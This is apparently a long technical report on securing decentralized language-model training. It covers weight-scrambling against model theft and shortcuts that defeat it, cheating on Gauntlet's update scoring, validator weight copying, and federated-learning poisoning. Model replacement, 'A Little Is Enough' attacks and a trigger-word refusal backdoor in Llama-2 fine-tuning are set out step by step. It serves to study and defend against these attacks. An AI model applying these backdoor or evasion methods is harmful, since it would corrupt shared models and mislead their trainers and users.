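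Long and colleagues' Unextractable Protocol Models (UPMs) are meant to close this gap by making stages from different moments incompatible. Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 8, so together they multiply by 48. If the participants double the first number and halve the second, they get 12 and 4, which still multiply to 48. If they then multiply the first by 4 and divide the second by 4, they get 48 and 1, which also multiply to 48. But a thief who combines the original first stage with the latest second stage has 6 and 1, which multiply to 6.

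Real stages use matrices instead of single numbers. Let $V$ be the last weight matrix of one stage and $U$ the first of the next. At regular intervals, the first stage generates a random invertible matrix $T$ and sends it to its neighbor. Both fold it into their weights and then delete it:

$$V \leftarrow VT, \qquad U \leftarrow T^{-1}U.$$

Since $VT\,T^{-1}U = VU$, the whole model still computes the same function. To combine a copy of the first stage from time $t$ with a copy of the second from a later time $t'$, a thief needs the product of all the matrices in between, $T(t+1)\cdots T(t')$. Dishonest participants can keep the latest $T$ instead of deleting it, which lets them combine copies taken one step apart. Newcomers therefore have to wait two steps before they get a stage.

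Transformers also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. These connections link a stage's input to its output, so a stage has to match both of its neighbors. Long and colleagues conclude that an attacker must collect all the stages within three consecutive steps.

### Tests and overheads

The scrambling works well in small tests. Long and colleagues applied 10,000 rounds to two already trained models, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). At 32 bits per weight, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. At 16 bits, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable, but keeping a more precise copy of the weights on disk solved this. Scrambling every 30 seconds made the 1-billion-parameter model respond about 3% more slowly and use 10% more GPU memory and 0.1% more bandwidth.

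They also trained three sizes of GPT-2 on 1.9 billion tokens. Scrambling every 100 steps made training take 1.6% longer, and the final loss stayed within 0.01 of ordinary training. These tests used the Muon optimizer. The more common AdamW keeps a running average of squared gradients, which participants can't convert along with the weights because squaring removes the signs they would need.

All these experiments simulated the network on a single machine. Pluralis-8B used AdamW, and its published training procedure includes no scrambling. Long and colleagues did not test scrambling with the compression that Pluralis uses. The two may be hard to combine, because the compression relies on every stage knowing the same fixed subspace and token table, while scrambling keeps changing the space the activations are in.

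### Ways around the scrambling

Scrambling doesn't stop an attacker who holds every stage at the same moment, because those stages still fit together. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that any attacker is small. If an attacker controls a fraction $p$ of the machines and each of the $S$ stages has $R$ copies, they estimate the attacker's chance of success over $T$ steps as roughly $(T-2)(3pR)^S$, which is tiny if $3pR$ is below about 0.2. They expect attackers to have at most 1% of the machines and each stage to have between 3 and 100 copies. With 1% of the machines and 100 copies, $3pR$ is 3 and the approximation no longer holds. Their exact formula then gives a 45% chance that a 16-stage model is exposed in any three consecutive steps.

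The design also seems open to a shortcut that these formulas leave out. Suppose an attacker holds stages 1 and 2 on Monday, and stages 2 and 3 on Friday. The attacker then has two copies of stage 2 that differ mainly by the scrambling. In the example with numbers, someone who saw 6 become 48 would know that it had been multiplied by 8. With matrices, the attacker can similarly solve for the combined change and use it to convert Monday's stage 1 to fit Friday's stages 2 and 3. The conversion is exact for a finished model and should be a good approximation late in training, when the weights change slowly.

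An attacker who repeats this along the pipeline only has to hold each pair of neighboring stages together at some point. Long and colleagues give a formula for this easier condition, but apply it only to models without skip connections. An attacker might control 1% of the machines in a run with 16 stages, three copies of each stage and 1,000 steps, which would take about eight hours at 30 seconds per step. The chance of success is around one in a hundred trillion if the attacker needs all the stages within three steps, but 99% if neighboring pairs are enough. Both figures assume that the organizers randomly reassign machines at every step. Long and colleagues recommend leaving machines in their stages, which would make the attack much slower, though an attacker could still leave and rejoin under new names.

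An attacker can also use activations to find the missing matrix. If the same text passes a boundary at two different times, the activations satisfy $X(t') = X(t)\,\hat{T}$, where $\hat{T}$ is the combined scrambling in between, and an attacker who recorded both can usually solve for $\hat{T}$. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the same input is unlikely to recur. They add that if an attacker in an earlier stage sent fake activations to force a match, the organizers could catch this by comparing them with those from other copies of the stage. These arguments are reasonable during training, but once the model is open to customers, an attacker could pay for access and send the same prompts repeatedly until they passed through its own machines at both times. For the 1-billion-parameter model, prompts totaling a few thousand tokens could be enough.

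### Relearning what is missing

An attacker with an incomplete or mismatched set of stages can also try to repair the model by training it further. Long and colleagues tested this on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with every layer taken from a different moment in training. Before the extra training, the combined model performed about as badly as one with random weights. Training it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a model from scratch to the same level, and reaching 17 took about 80%.

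These numbers are probably too reassuring for a real pipeline. A stage of Orion-100B contains five or six layers that still fit together, so the thief would have fewer mismatches to repair. The thief could also freeze the stolen weights and learn only the missing matrix at each boundary. In the test model, that matrix has $2{,}048^2$ entries, or about 4.2 million. Even with a mismatch at each of 15 boundaries, the thief would have to learn only 63 million numbers instead of a billion. Long and colleagues report no test of this.

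Without scrambling, an attacker who has 15 of 16 stages can keep them fixed and train a replacement for the missing one. Long and colleagues mention this attack but do not measure how much compute it takes. It probably takes much less than repairing a fully scrambled model, since most of the network already works and guides the training of the rest. Someone who had collected the five body stages of Pluralis-8B would have to replace both the head and the tail, but would already have the fixed part of the token table if the run stored it at every stage, as Ramasinghe and colleagues describe.

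Long and colleagues argue that even an attack costing 10% as much as the original training would be too expensive for individuals or groups of attackers. That may be enough to stop participants from secretly selling a model. But if the original training cost $100 million, the attack would cost $10 million, which a rival company or a government could easily pay.

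## Scoring and paying strangers for their updates

Even if organizers keep the model from participants, they still depend on the work participants send back. When a run pays for this work, participants can profit by faking it. At Cruz's price of $50 an hour, a server for Covenant-72B costs about $1,200 a day, but someone who copies another participant's update needs no GPUs.

Templar trained Templar-1B, a 1.2-billion-parameter model, on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in a cryptocurrency called TAO. The best participants could earn up to 28 TAO a day, according to Learn Bittensor's *τemplar* page.

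Gauntlet, a scoring system by Lidin and colleagues, measures how much each participant's update improves the model. Another way to catch fake updates is to repeat part of a participant's training and compare the results. But a strict comparison would reject work from participants who improved on their instructions, for example by training on more data, and Lidin and colleagues wanted to allow such improvements.

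### How Gauntlet scores an update

At the end of each round, participants have a short window to upload their updates. A validator then runs checks that need little compute on many of the updates, and a test that needs much more on a few.

The cheap checks cover whether the update arrived on time, whether it has the right format and whether the participant's copy of the model is current. For the last one, the validator compares $N$ sampled weights with its own:

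$$\text{SyncScore} = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\theta_i^{\text{validator}} - \theta_i^{\text{participant}}\right|.$$

In Templar-1B, the outer step used only the sign of the combined update, so each weight moved up or down by the learning rate $\alpha$ every round. Dividing the average difference by $\alpha$ gives a rough count of missed rounds, and a participant fails if the count exceeds 3. The count can be too low, because a weight that went up in one missed round and down in the next shows no difference. If the directions were random, a participant could miss about 14 rounds before the count exceeded 3.

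For the expensive test, the validator picks a few participants at random. It applies each one's update $\Delta_p$ to a copy of the model and measures how far the loss $L$ falls on a random sample of text $D$:

$$\text{LossScore}_p(D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta_p, D)$$

The step size $\beta$ is smaller than the learning rate because one participant's update is noisier than the average of many. If the step is too large, even a good update can increase the loss.

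LossScores vary a lot between rounds, even for a participant who changes nothing, but the ranking within a round is more consistent. Gauntlet therefore treats each round as a match between the participants it tests and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. The resulting LossRating lets the validator compare participants it has never tested in the same round. In a simulation by Lidin and colleagues, a participant who trained on 800,000 tokens per round earned a clearly higher rating than one who trained on the standard 400,000. A third, who fell three rounds behind, quickly dropped in the ratings.

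Gauntlet also assigns each participant its own portion of the data, $D_p$. Training on a text usually lowers the loss on that text more than on other texts, so the validator checks whether the update helps more on the assigned data than on a random sample. It keeps a running average of the results:

$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}_p(D_p) - \text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{rand}})\big)$$

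The constant $\gamma$ determines how slowly the average changes. If an update does better on the assigned data 90% of the time, $\mu_p$ settles around 0.8. A participant who ignores the assigned data should do better on it only about half the time, which gives an average near zero. Each time a participant fails a quick check, the validator multiplies $\mu_p$ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to less than a quarter of its previous value.

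### From scores to payment

A participant's final score is

$$\text{PeerScore}_p = \mu_p \times \text{LossRating}_p.$$

Multiplying the two means that a participant has to do well on both. An update that only helps on the assigned data earns a poor rating, while a copied update may earn a good rating but has a $\mu_p$ near zero. Gauntlet then subtracts the lowest score $m$ from everyone's score and pays in proportion to the square:

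$$x_p = \frac{(\text{PeerScore}_p - m)^2}{\sum_k (\text{PeerScore}_k - m)^2}$$

Lidin and colleagues chose the square so that someone with ten GPUs would use them for one good update instead of registering ten weak participants. Suppose that the lowest score is zero and that everyone else's squared scores add up to 1,000:

| What the owner of the machines does | Scores | Sum of squares | Share of the pay |
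|---|---|---|---|
| Registers once and uses all the compute | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |
| Splits the compute between two accounts | 5 and 5 | 50 | 4.8% |
| Submits the full work under two accounts, undetected | 10 and 10 | 200 | 16.7% |

Splitting the compute halves the sum of squares, so splitting doesn't pay. But submitting the same work twice doubles the sum, which is one reason for the assigned-data test.

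The example assumes that half the compute earns half the score, but scores depend on rankings, which may not be proportional to compute. If half the compute earned a score of 8, two accounts would have a sum of squares of 128 instead of 100. When the lowest score is zero, splitting earns more if half the compute gets more than about 71% of the full score. The lowest score can also be negative, because $\mu_p$ can be. If it were −10, subtracting it before squaring would give 400 for one account scoring 10 and a total of 450 for two scoring 5. Lidin and colleagues do not report whether splitting was profitable in practice.

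### Copying, duplicating and coasting

To copy an update, a participant has to download it and upload it again before the window closes. At the connection limits given for Covenant-72B, the download would take about half a minute and the upload almost two and a half minutes, though faster links would shorten both. The copied update was trained on someone else's data, so it should help no more on the copier's assigned data than on a random sample. Lidin and colleagues describe how participants in Covenant-72B received a negative score if their update helped more on the random data than on their assigned data. But participants' assigned data could overlap in that run, which probably made some copies harder to detect.

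A more careful copier might pass the assigned-data test, because the test checks only which of the two improvements is larger, not by how much. The copier could train briefly on its assigned data and add the result to a copied update. The copied part would provide most of the general improvement, and the small addition might be enough to pass the test.

Someone who registers twice faces a similar test, because each account has its own data. An update trained only on the first account's data should do no better than chance on the second account's test. But the participant could train one update on both accounts' data and submit it twice. That update should help more on each account's data than on random text, so both accounts would pass. Validators could look for identical updates, although the participant could hide the match with small changes.

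Participants who train on too little data should fall in the rankings, but only once a validator tests them. Templar-1B had up to 250 registered participants, and the validators tested five per round. If all 250 were active, the validators would have tested each one about once every 50 rounds, or every 70 minutes at 84 seconds per round.

This delay makes it possible to earn a good rating and then stop working, which Learn Bittensor lists among the known cheats. The validator ran the quick checks on the 15 highest-scoring participants every round, so one that simply switched off its machines would lose three-quarters of its $\mu_p$ in about seven minutes. But these checks do not measure the quality of updates. A participant that kept its weights up to date and sent worthless updates in the right format could keep its rating until the next loss test, and those updates would go into the model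 until then.

### What happened on live networks

Templar-1B ran for 20,000 rounds. In each round, the software combined the updates of the 15 highest-scoring participants, weighting them equally. The run produced a usable model, but Lidin and colleagues do not say how many participants cheated.

Covenant-72B's participation figures are not enough to answer this either. On average, participants submitted 24.4 updates per round and 16.9 were accepted, so 7.5 were excluded. At least 4.4 of those exclusions were due to a limit of 20 updates per round, since the organizers deliberately kept more participants active than there were places so that they could replace dropouts. The remaining 3.1 or fewer include technical faults and poor updates as well as suspected copying. Updates from undetected cheaters would be among the 16.9 accepted.

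Individual exploits are better documented. According to Learn Bittensor, someone disrupted the whole Templar network one Christmas Day by sending updates with extremely large values, and the developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem. Templar-1B scaled all updates to the same size before combining them, which limits this kind of attack.

After training Covenant-72B, Covenant AI started Crusades, a contest for improving the training process. The team admitted in a session summarized in TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* that participants "broke" the first version within a day. The team had to replace it. The organizers normally give the winner about 5% of the tokens set aside for participants and destroy the rest. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* reports that they destroy all of these tokens if they detect an exploit.

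Detecting copies can also hurt honest participants. Covenant AI's reinforcement learning network, Grail, compares participants' rollouts to find copies. Until April 2026, it reduced both participants' scores to zero whenever it found a match, including the score of the one who had done the work. A participant could therefore have wiped out a competitor's score by using a disposable account to copy its rollouts. *fix(validation): directional gating for copycat detection* (erfanMhi, 2026) describes a correction that compares upload times and penalizes only the later uploader. If the times don't show who copied whom, neither participant loses its score.

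The test networks of Nous Research and Gensyn, another decentralized training company, provide less evidence. *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* explains that Nous initially admitted only approved machines, so its network did not test how strangers behave. Gensyn let anyone join. Its *RL Swarm* describes a leaderboard that awards points for participation and lets users link several machines to one account. Participation also earned users bonus tokens in Gensyn's token sale, which gave them a reason to inflate their participation. Neither document mentions cheating.

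Similar rewards attracted fake machines on io.net, a network for renting GPUs. Its chief executive said people had set them up in the hope of receiving free tokens, according to the Protos article *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop*.

### Validators who copy each other's scores

Validators also have a reason to avoid work. On Bittensor, several validators can score the same participants, and each puts down a deposit of tokens, called a stake. A formula called Yuma Consensus combines their scores, giving more weight to validators with larger stakes. It also pays validators more if their scores are close to the consensus.

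This makes copying profitable. An honest validator has to pay for GPUs, and its scores differ somewhat from everyone else's because it tests different participants on different text. A copier can submit the stake-weighted median of the published scores, which is likely to be closer to the consensus than any honest validator's scores. Learn Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* reports that many large copiers did this and earned more per token of stake than honest validators. If most validators copy, the few who still run tests determine everyone's pay, and their mistakes can go uncorrected.

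Opentensor, the organization behind Bittensor, observed the problem itself and proposed a remedy called commit-reveal in *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024). It works as follows:

1. The validator computes its scores and adds a random number.
2. It publishes a hash of both, a short code that reveals neither but would change if either did.
3. After a delay, it publishes the scores and the random number, and the network checks them against the hash.

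Without the random number, unchanged scores would produce the same hash each time, and a copier who had seen the hash before would recognize the scores. In Bittensor's Commit Reveal 3.0, which launched in December 2024, validators instead encrypt their scores, and the network reveals them automatically after the delay.

Copiers now have to use old scores, which costs them money only if the correct scores have changed. Opentensor simulated a copier with 5% of the stake on 30 of Bittensor's subnets, the separate projects that the network hosts. With a long enough delay, the copier earned less per token than the median validator on 20 of them. But its return did not fall below 82% of the median on any subnet, and Opentensor calculates that only below that point would the copier earn more by handing its stake to an honest validator. On five subnets where the delay worked comparatively well, the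 copier still earned about 95% of the median. These returns do not account for the cost of running tests, which a copier avoids.

Gauntlet's scores may be especially easy to copy. Gauntlet uses long-term ratings because single LossScores are erratic, but stable ratings also keep old scores accurate for longer. TrustedStake, a company that helps people avoid staking with copiers, calls the difference in returns between copiers and honest validators "now negligible", as TAO Daily reported in *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*. But even with equal returns, validators would profit more from copying because it is cheaper.

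### Does a good score mean useful work?

Participants can also do real training but adjust it to raise their scores. LossScore measures how far the loss falls immediately, whereas the organizers want a good model at the end of the run, and the two can conflict. For example, lowering the learning rate often reduces the loss at once but slows later progress, so developers usually do it near the end of training. A participant who did it too early might score better while contributing less. Participants are under strong pressure to experiment. Learn Bittensor warns that those who use only Templar's default software lose their places on the network.

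Templar-1B may show this effect. In the first half of the run, its loss fell faster per round than in a conventional AdamW run with 15 participants and 120 billion tokens. Lidin and colleagues suggest that participants processed more data or tuned their settings "to instantaneously improve loss", and they count both as successes of the incentives. But the final models were about equally good:

| Test | Templar-1B | AdamW |
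|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 59.2% | 58.9% |

Templar-1B used an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens, a range given because nobody could measure how many tokens participants processed. If the higher figure is right, the extra work brought little benefit. The runs being compared also used different optimizers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the incentives from that of the training method.

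LossScore is also limited because it tests each update alone. If 15 participants send updates that correct the same weakness, each can score well even though the last few add little. An update that teaches the model something rare might be more valuable to the group but barely affect the loss on a small random sample. The test can also miss a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the sample.

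Payment can motivate participants to produce more of what the organizers measure. Templar Research reported in *grail-v0* that a single A100 running Grail's default software generates about 128 rollouts in each time window, while the top participant generated more than 7,000. Much of the difference probably came from using more chips. In Covenant-72B, however, participants stopped improving their methods. According to TAO Daily's summary, the team blamed token prices and the cost of B200 chips, which left participants little room to optimize. Thin profits also make cheating more tempting, because it avoids most of the hardware cost.

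The updates that Gauntlet selected were useful enough to bring Covenant-72B to about the level of LLaMA-2-70B. This does not show that Gauntlet paid each participant fairly, since a run can succeed even if some of the money goes to people who contributed little.

Macrocosmos chose a different system after its earlier Bittensor competition, in which all the rewards went to the best model and participants kept their models to themselves. In IOTA, as Quinque and colleagues describe it, validators repeat a participant's calculations and pay a fixed amount for each batch processed correctly. Participants therefore gain nothing by splitting the work between accounts or tuning updates to lower the loss. But they also have no reason to find better training methods, because validators accept only results that they can reproduce.

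## What federated learning research found about malicious participants

Researchers first studied untrusted contributors in federated learning, in which many devices or organizations train a shared model without handing over their private data. Google introduced the technique around 2016 and used it to predict the next word in Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, in which each device trains on its own data and sends back only its update, and a server averages the updates. A round of DiLoCo works in much the same way, so attacks on the averaging step work on both. But phone networks differ from open-internet runs in ways that affect how much harm an attacker can do.

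### How one participant can replace the model

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that averaging gives no protection against an attacker who knows the other participants' updates, because that single attacker can choose an update that sets the average to any value.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, turned this into a practical way to plant a backdoor, which they call model replacement. Suppose that $n$ participants send pseudo-gradients $\delta_i$ and the server subtracts their average from the shared weights $\theta$:

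$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

The attacker, participant $n$, has trained a model $X$ that works normally apart from the backdoor. To make $\theta_{\text{new}}$ equal $X$, it has to send

$$\delta_n = n(\theta - X) - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\delta_i \approx n(\theta - X).$$

Honest updates mostly cancel out late in training, so the attacker can ignore their sum and send its ordinary update, $\theta - X$, multiplied by $n$.

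For example, suppose that a weight is 2.0, there are ten participants, and the attacker wants the weight to be 2.5. The nine honest pseudo-gradients add up to 0.1. If the attacker sends its ordinary pseudo-gradient of −0.5, the new weight is $2.0 - (0.1 - 0.5)/10 = 2.04$. If it sends −5 instead, the new weight is $2.0 - (0.1 - 5)/10 = 2.49$.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on an image classifier trained by 100 participants, ten of whom contributed in each round. The attack aimed to make the classifier label certain cars, such as those with racing stripes, as birds. One attacker in one round was enough to make the backdoor work almost every time, and the classifier remained just as accurate on other images. In a second test, about 80,000 simulated phone users trained a word predictor, and the attacker tried to make it complete "pasta from Astoria is" and similar phrases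 with a chosen word. With eight malicious users, the backdoor worked about half the time on average. An attacker who only tampered with training data needed at least 400 malicious users to match that.

Later training can erase a backdoor. In the word predictor, backdoors planted early in training soon disappeared, while those planted near the end tended to last.

The simplest defense is norm bounding, in which the server shrinks any update longer than a limit $\tau$ to length $\tau$. With a limit of 0.5 in the example above, the attacker could move the weight by only 0.05 per round. It would need ten rounds, during which the other participants might move the weight back. Templar-1B's rescaling of updates had a similar effect.

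Norm bounding can fail against a larger group of malicious participants. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues limited update sizes and added some noise, several backdoors still worked if the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round. Stricter limits stopped the attack but made the model less accurate. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) still describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems.

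### Robust averages, and attacks that look normal

Researchers also looked for alternatives to averaging that ignore suspicious updates. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum. If up to $f$ of the $n$ updates may be malicious, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbors and uses only the update with the smallest total. Their proof that this works requires $n > 2f + 2$ and honest participants whose data come from the same source. A variant, MultiKrum, averages several of the updates with the smallest totals. Other rules treat each weight separately. The median takes the middle value, and the trimmed mean drops extreme values before averaging.

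These rules assume that malicious updates stand out, but *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that they don't have to. The attacker uses the machines it controls to estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values for each weight. Those machines then all send $\mu + z\sigma$, with $z$ small enough that the values they send look like normal variation.

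Suppose an attacker controls 24 of 50 machines. To control the median, it needs a majority of 26, so two honest machines have to send values further from the mean than the attacker's. In a normal distribution, about 4% of values, or two in 50, are more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Baruch and colleagues therefore set $z$ to 1.75.

They tested milder versions of the attack on a small image classifier with 51 machines. Without an attack, it was 59.6% accurate.

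| Rule | Share of accuracy lost to sabotage (20% malicious) | Backdoor success (24% malicious) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan (Krum followed by a trimmed mean) | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

The plain average did best because it mixed the malicious values with those from all the honest machines. Krum did worst because the malicious update was close to everyone else's, so Krum often chose it and discarded the rest. But a server cannot just use plain averaging, since model replacement defeats it.

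Mathematicians have since worked out how much protection any such rule can offer. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, nine years after Krum appeared. They measure a rule's error as the squared distance between its result and the true average of the honest updates, divided by the variance of those updates. In the worst case, no rule can keep this below

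$$\frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

Covenant-72B used about 17 updates per round. If two were malicious, the bound would be 2/13. Its square root is about 0.39, so the attackers could shift the result by up to 0.39 times the typical distance between an honest update and the honest average. With five malicious updates, this rises to 0.85. Ordinary sampling noise in an average of 15 honest updates is about 0.26 on the same scale, so a shift of 0.39 might not look unusual. But the noise changes direction each round and largely cancels out, while attackers can keep pushing the same way.

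### How many attackers are realistic?

Many early papers assumed that the attacker controlled between 20% and 50% of the participants. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) pointed out that 25% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy and modify phones at about $25 each or take over other people's, and could earn more by using hacked phones for bank fraud. The researchers consider 0.1% of participants a realistic upper limit for attackers who only feed in bad data and 0.01% for those who rewrite updates.

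At these levels, most attacks did limited damage even with plain averaging. When 0.1% of the devices trained on mislabeled data, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. Attackers who rewrote their updates did more damage. On a dataset of shopping records, they reduced accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4% while making up only 0.01% of devices. But with norm bounding, even a 1% share of attackers reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most tests, and more complicated rules did no better.

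Federated learning on phones is hard to attack mainly because the server picks a small random sample of devices each round. In one of the simulations, the server chose 50 of 34,000 devices. An attacker controlling 0.01% of the devices would have one chosen in only about one round in 200, and honest devices could repair the damage in between.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks that make a model worse in general, not backdoors. They also assumed that the service provider keeps out fake accounts. Federated learning among organizations such as banks or hospitals has at most about 100 participants, all of whom contribute in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered rewritten updates unrealistic in that setting because the members sign contracts and have professionally maintained software.

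### Hiding updates from the server also hides attacks

Updates can reveal the private data behind them. Take a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$, so that its output is $z = Wx + b$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $z$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = g\,x^{\top}.$$

Someone who sees a layer's bias gradient $g$ and its weight gradient can recover the layer's input $x$ by dividing a row of the weight gradient by the matching entry of $g$. If the input is (3, 5) and the first entry of $g$ is 0.2, the first row of the weight gradient is (0.6, 1.0), and dividing it by 0.2 gives (3, 5). When a batch contains many examples, their gradients add up and simple division no longer works. An attacker can instead guess the data, compute the gradient that the guess would produce, and adjust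 the guess until the two gradients match. In language models, the table that turns tokens into vectors can reveal words directly, because a participant may change only the entries for words in its own texts, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor.

Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cem have updates of 2, 5 and −1. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds to their update and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 40 for Ann and Ben, 7 for Ann and Cem, and 13 for Ben and Cem, they send:

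- Ann: $2 + 40 + 7 = 49$
- Ben: $5 - 40 + 13 = -22$
- Cem: $-1 - 7 - 13 = -21$

These numbers reveal nothing individually, but they add up to 6, the same as the original updates.

However, if Cem sends a huge number to take over the model, the server can't tell who sent it. It also can't limit the size of his update or compare it with the others, so norm bounding, Krum and the median don't work in their usual form. Bagdasaryan and colleagues described building such checks into secure aggregation as a difficult open problem.

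Google has since moved training off the phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that now trains Gboard models. Phones upload encrypted data, and servers with confidential computing hardware decrypt it and train on it. The hardware gives the decryption keys only to programs that Google has already published. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) had suggested moving part of the process into such hardware. Google made the change for privacy and to train larger models, but it also limits attackers. A hacked phone can still upload false text, but it can no longer write its own gradient. The protected program could also check each person's data without showing it to Google. Open-internet runs cannot copy this approach, because they rely on participants for the computing power that Google now supplies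 itself.

### Federated language models

Recent experiments with language models mostly involve fine-tuning, which needs far less computing power than training from scratch. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) had 16 participants fine-tune Llama-2-7B without a central server. Each trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and averaged it with its neighbors' adapters. One attacker trained its adapter to make the model refuse any request that contained a trigger word such as "BadMagic".

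The backdoor spread to participants who had never seen the poisoned data, and they then passed it on. The attack made almost no visible difference for the first twelve rounds, but by the end, the worst-affected honest model refused 78% of requests containing the trigger, compared with 5% when there was no attacker.

The Chorus defense tests how an adapter behaves instead of comparing its numbers with those of other adapters. Participants give a new adapter an example of a refusal, check how readily it copies the example, and vote on whether to accept it. Backdoored adapters copy the example more often. Together with a second test for memorized refusals, this reduced the backdoor's average success rate among the attacker's neighbors from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. Chorus wrongly rejected no more than 4.7% of honest adapters. An existing method that looks for unusual update directions rejected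 more than a third of honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. Chorus only looks for refusals, so a backdoor that made a model write insecure code would need a different test.

*Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning a model with 72 billion parameters on a system that requires participants and validators to put down a stake. It reports that the system reduced the success of attacks by 68%. However, the eight participants were simulated government agencies on a single computing cluster, so the experiment does not show how strangers with real money at stake would behave.

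### How open-internet runs compare

| | Phone network | Group of organizations | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Thousands to billions | 2 to 100 | At least 70 over the run |
| Updates used per round | A small random sample | Everyone's | 16.9 on average |
| Training data | Private and varied | Private and varied | Public and assigned |
| Who can see single updates | The server, or nobody with secure aggregation | The server, or nobody with secure aggregation | Every participant |
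| Main obstacle for attackers | Having to control many phones | Contracts and professional security | Gauntlet's scoring |

Covenant-72B had about as few participants as a group of banks, but its organizers knew as little about them as Google knows about phone owners. Shejwalkar and colleagues' reassuring results therefore do not apply. A single server that contributes one of 17 updates has a share of about 6%, almost 600 times what they consider realistic for rewritten updates on phones. It can also contribute in every round if its scores stay high enough. Four servers would have a share of 24%, as in Baruch and colleagues' backdoor test. At Cruz's price, the four would cost $4,800 a day. The attacker would still have to get them all past Gauntlet, but if it succeeded, the network's payments for the poisoned updates would cover some of the cost.

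The conflict between privacy and inspection largely disappears because the training text is public. Organizers do not need secure aggregation and can examine every update. Rebuilding the data from an update would be pointless, and difficult because each update combines many inner steps and is heavily compressed. Gauntlet's assigned-data test relies on the traces that training data leave in an update. But attackers can examine the updates too. Baruch and colleagues' attacker had to estimate normal variation from its own machines, whereas a participant in Covenant-72B could measure it from everyone's earlier updates.

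Robust averaging also reduces accuracy less when everyone's data come from the same source. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that using the median lowered their word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack, and they attribute such losses partly to differences between users' data. In an open run, honest updates should be more alike, which also makes malicious updates harder to disguise. Honest updates will still differ somewhat, because participants train on different amounts of text and choose their own settings.

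Compression causes a new problem for rules that treat each weight separately, such as the median. Each participant in Covenant-72B sent values for only a small fraction of the weights. With 17 updates, the median change to a weight would be zero unless at least nine participants had sent a value for it, so most of the model would stop learning. Krum and MultiKrum avoid this because they compare whole updates, but Krum would discard 16 of the 17 updates each round.

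Attackers in a permissionless run can also choose when to take part, whereas in federated learning on phones they have to wait until the server selects one of their devices. They can join a permissionless run shortly before training ends, when a backdoor is most likely to last, although they first need time to earn a good rating.

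## Poisoned contributions in language model training

A participant who wants to harm a language model can try to stop training, make the model slightly worse without anyone noticing, or plant a backdoor. These attacks show up in different ways, so a defense against one may not help against the others.

An attack that stops a run is easy to notice because the loss jumps within a few steps. The organizers can then go back to an earlier checkpoint and look for the participant responsible. They lose the work done since that checkpoint.

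Subtle sabotage is harder to recognize because nobody knows how good the model would have been without it. It could look just like an ordinary stall in training, such as the one late in Covenant-72B's run. To tell the two apart, organizers have to test individual contributions or repeat some of the work.

A backdoor may not affect the loss, since the trigger need not appear in ordinary text. To detect it, organizers have to come across the trigger by chance or find a test that works without it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that models with a backdoor may also pass safety tests. Participants can plant backdoors through updates, through activations or, as *Hail to the Thief* (2025) demonstrated, through rollouts.

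### A defense from before the large runs

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) presents a protocol for strangers to train a model together on public data without a trusted server. A public random seed determines which data each participant uses, so anyone can repeat anyone else's calculation.

1. Each participant computes its gradient, cuts it into as many parts as there are participants, and publishes a hash of each part. It can no longer change the parts without the others noticing.
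2. Each participant collects the same part from everyone, combines these versions into one, publishes a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
3. The participants jointly generate a random number that none of them can predict or control. They use it to check that everyone combined the parts correctly.
4. The same number picks one or more validators and the participants they will check. A validator repeats the other participant's calculation instead of computing a gradient of its own for the next step.
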